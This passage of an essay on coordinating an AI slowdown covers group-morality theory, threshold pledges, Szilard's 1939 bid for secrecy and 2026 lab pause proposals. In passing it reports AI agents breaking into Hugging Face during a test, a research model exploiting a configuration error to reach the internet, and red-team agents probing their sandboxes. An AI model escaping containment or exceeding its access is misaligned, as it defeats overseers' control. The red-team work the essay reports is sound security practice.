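If neither pushes, each has done the best thing available given what the other did, since pushing alone would have reduced the result from 6 to 0. Both have followed the theory perfectly, yet the result is 4 lower than if both had pushed. They would also have followed the theory perfectly by both pushing, so it doesn't determine which outcome they should aim for.

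Regan's own theory, which he called co-operative utilitarianism, tells people to co-operate with whoever else is willing to. Each person should:

1. be willing to take part in the best joint plan
2. find out who else is willing
3. work out the best plan for the willing, given how the unwilling will behave
4. do his or her part in it

Suppose a dangerous project has 50 engineers and cannot continue if 30 of them refuse to work on it. If 35 are willing to refuse, they should do so under Regan's theory. If only 10 are willing, refusing would change nothing, so under the theory they don't have to sacrifice their jobs. An engineer therefore has to find out how many of her colleagues would join her, because whether her own refusal would stop the project doesn't settle what she ought to do. That is hard to find out when everyone is afraid to speak first.

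Frank Jackson's *Group Morality* (1987) argues that a group can act wrongly even if each member acts rightly. For example, if everyone on a busy motorway drives too fast, a driver who slows down alone may cause a crash, so each driver is right to keep up. But the drivers as a group are wrong to go so fast, because they could all slow down together. Parfit had once held that each of two simultaneous shooters acts wrongly, but he came to a view similar to Jackson's in his 1988 draft. This means that an AI researcher who has done nothing wrong individually may still be part of a group that has acted wrongly.

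On Jackson's view, the group must change even though every member is already doing the right thing, which leaves it unclear who should fix the problem. One answer is that the members have a duty to organise. Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even a random collection of strangers can be to blame for failing to become a group. If one passenger on an underground train starts to strangle another, the rest may each be too weak to stop him alone, but they can be expected to stop him together. In a 2013 article, Stephanie Collins described each person's duty in such cases as a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can act.

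This duty is harder to escape with the replacement excuse. An engineer whose refusal would achieve nothing can still ask her colleagues what they think, and doing so may achieve more than resigning. Suppose an evening of conversations raises the chance of a successful joint refusal by one percentage point, and the refusal would delay a dangerous model by three months. The expected delay is about 22 hours, while an average employee might cause a delay of three hours by leaving. These figures are invented, and the chance could be far smaller at a company that punishes organisers.

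### A pledge with a threshold

A conditional pledge can show how many people are willing to act without anyone having to go first. Each person makes a promise that becomes binding only if enough others make the same one. Economists call this an assurance contract, and crowdfunding websites use it when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target.

Take the same 50 engineers, with a pledge that comes into force at 30 signatures. Suppose one engineer would lose $100,000 by refusing to work on the project, and would think it worth $1 million of her own money to see it stopped. She guesses how many of her colleagues will refuse if she just announces her own refusal, or sign if there is a pledge, and uses the same guess for both:

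| How many others join | Chance | She refuses unconditionally | She signs the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 or fewer | 55% | loses $100,000 | loses nothing |
| exactly 29 | 5% | gains $900,000 | gains $900,000 |
| 30 or more | 40% | loses $100,000 | loses $100,000 |

The figures in the table are relative to staying at her desk. On average, refusing unconditionally costs her $50,000, while signing the pledge gains her $5,000. The pledge is better because it protects her when too few people join.

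The pledge doesn't protect her from signing when her signature isn't needed. In the last row, the others would have stopped the project without her, so a selfish engineer might leave the signing to them. If enough people think like that, the pledge fails. Setting the threshold at all 50 would remove this temptation, but one person could then block the plan.

People also have to keep the promise. In the Free State Project, libertarians pledged to move to New Hampshire once 20,000 of them had signed. They reached that number in 2016, but by 2022 only about 6,000 had moved. An engineer's pledge would be easier to keep because she wouldn't have to move, and easier to check because her colleagues would see her at work. The same approach could work between companies if they had a way to check on one another. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers stop together when tests reveal dangerous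 capabilities, and cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause in such cases.

### Szilard's letter to Paris

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, tried to get other researchers to join him in withholding results. German chemists had just split the uranium atom. Szilard realised that if each split released extra neutrons, these might split further atoms in a chain reaction and make a bomb possible, and he feared that Germany would build it. In February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was working on the same question, to suggest that they might keep such results to themselves.

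In March, Joliot's team published its finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Szilard, Enrico Fermi and their colleagues in New York had reached the same result and asked an American journal to hold back their papers while they tried again to persuade the French team to withhold its work. Joliot replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because the American press had already reported related work. The New York papers then came out too. In April, the French team published an estimate of how many neutrons each split released. Within days, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German war ministry about the possibility of a new explosive.

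Szilard's plan could work only if everyone agreed to it. Once Joliot declined, the New York team would have gained little by keeping quiet, and each of them could truthfully say that someone else would publish anyway. The plan faced other obstacles too. Fermi disliked secrecy and gave way reluctantly, and other laboratories could have found the neutrons within weeks.

Scientists did better in 1940, when American journals began to hold back papers on fission. The withheld results included Fermi's measurement showing that pure graphite could be used in a reactor. German physicists measured impure graphite, concluded that graphite wouldn't work, and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this set back their work. The secrecy also had an unintended effect in the Soviet Union, where the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing,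 guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge him to start a bomb project.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

AI researchers tried to form a joint position of their own in the summer of 2026. In June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026), Anthropic called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow the development of new frontier models. On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Amodei and two of Anthropic's other founders, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, signed it.

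Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers wanted the means to slow AI down if that ever became necessary, but did not say that it already was. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and Axios noted that the signers acknowledged no single lab could realistically slow down alone.

Signing committed nobody to stop working on anything, so it was much less than a conditional pledge. Most signers also risked very little because their employers approved, and an engineer who intended to keep racing could have signed too. But when labs race mainly because they distrust each other, as in the first situation above, it helps to learn that more than a thousand people at rival companies want the option of slowing down. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, called the letter the most important in years,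 partly because it showed how much support such a statement could get.

Some people were still reluctant to be named. The copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatures from the first day, and 267 of them, nearly a quarter, are anonymous. A colleague who wonders whether anyone on her team would join her learns little from an anonymous signature. With a conditional pledge, organizers could keep every name secret until the pledge reached its threshold, then publish them all at once.

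### Amodei's three steps and the replies

On 12 September Amodei went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He also cited an incident in July in which a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. He proposed three steps:

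1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Each step answers the replacement excuse at a higher level than the last. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. The evaluators would also make the later steps more credible, because companies are more likely to keep to a limit if someone can check that their rivals are keeping to it too.

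Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply fully endorsed the plan. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Withholding them would help against criminal misuse, but not against a system that escapes from the lab training it.

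The main sponsors of three state AI safety laws had already asked for the second step. In a letter of 4 September (New York State Assembly, 2026), they called on the labs to work together and said that coordinated efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

The second step has a legal problem. The Sherman Act, America's main antitrust law, forbids competitors to agree to produce less. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei had written that companies would need a waiver to coordinate their pace, and that Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. Within a week, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI, arguing that Amodei's essay was an offer and that the friendly replies accepted it. The case was still undecided on 19 November, when Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir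 más despacio (Video)* (2026) summarised the lawyers' views. Two former antitrust officials thought companies needed no exemption to work together on safety. The law firm Vinson & Elkins agreed that joint safety tests are lawful, but thought an agreement to slow innovation came close to what the law exists to prevent.

Employees may have more freedom than their employers to act together. American antitrust law has exempted workers who organize in unions since 1914, although it is unclear whether the exemption would cover engineers who refused work because it was dangerous to the public.

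Smaller companies had a different complaint. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, told NPR that a slowdown agreed among private companies would lock in the advantage of the few labs with the most computing power and money. He may well be right about the effect, and his objection shows why a fair agreement is hard to design. Limiting every company's speed preserves the leaders' lead, but if the limit applies only to the leaders, the companies behind them become the "someone else" who would do the work anyway.

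Governments were less receptive. President Trump wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. That complaint has some basis, since Amodei also wants tighter limits on chip sales to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Each government had reason to suspect that a slowdown would mainly benefit the other.

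### What rivals did during the pauses

Some labs did slow down, without a waiver or a treaty. The table lists the main cases.

| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August |
| Anthropic | Some higher-risk training | Several weeks, disclosed 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | Late September to 1 October |
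| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then shelved |
| Anthropic | Start of training for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

Each company was mainly responding to problems with its own systems. OpenAI used the August pause to secure its research environments after the attack on Hugging Face. It paused again in September because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

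Rivals reacted differently to the August pause. *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published an essay arguing almost the opposite case, that companies should distribute superintelligence as widely as possible. But Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, thought the whole frontier seemed "sort of paused" that month. He compared it to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, though the labs had no formal agreement.

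The slowdown was brief. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, while OpenAI's second pause was still in force. In the first days of October, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, Anthropic released another model, OpenAI began introducing a new version of ChatGPT, and Google announced an AI agent for offices. These events don't show that anyone rushed to exploit OpenAI's pause, because companies finish training a model well before they release it, and these products would probably have appeared anyway.

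OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't announce it until 23 October. It had set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, and according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found previously unknown flaws, which the company then fixed. So even a pause of about a week was useful. OpenAI doesn't seem to have fallen behind, either. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, it said it was still holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, it had released a successor, Astra 6.2, by late November.

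A leading company stopped important training twice within about two months and was still releasing frontier models in November, which is some evidence against the claim that no lab can slow down alone without falling behind. But the pauses were short, and a lab can make up for two lost weeks more easily than for a lost year. Nobody outside the companies knows how much the pauses delayed later models, or whether rivals would have held back during a longer one.

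### From October to December

In late November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with an outline for legislation. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he thinks people can build it safely. He also wrote that a leading company can pull others towards better practices, but conceded that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

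The three reasons need to be separated. If Amodei's only objection to a pause is that others would carry on, he should support one that included everyone. If he would oppose even that, he isn't relying on the replacement excuse and has to defend building AI on its merits. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. Thezvi also argues that Anthropic induces others to race by racing towards superintelligence itself, so its rivals' speed is partly a response to its own.

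Anthropic announced two further steps on its own. It put off training its next model for at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. It also wants other companies to slow down (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Amodei suggested that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to an Axios report reprinted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The gap between 14 days and 60 is a rough guide to how much longer he thinks a company can wait when its rivals must wait too.

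On the same day, 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep people in control. According to Ya Libnan, none of them promised to match Anthropic's delay. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new laws. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed the proposals as rules that giant companies can afford but start-ups can't.

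There was more progress on checking. Outside evaluators have started work inside Anthropic, though thezvi says the labs have not given them the full access they promised. The United States has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. OpenAI published figures for how well its models predict text at the end of their first stage of training, and suggested that labs use this measure to pace themselves. A shared measure like this would let companies make conditional promises about their speed and check whether the others were keeping theirs.

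The people who train AI models may be more willing to stop than their employers are. Ya Libnan reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. Those who want to stop don't know how many colleagues would join them. A pledge that took effect once half of a training team had signed would let them find out before anyone had to resign.
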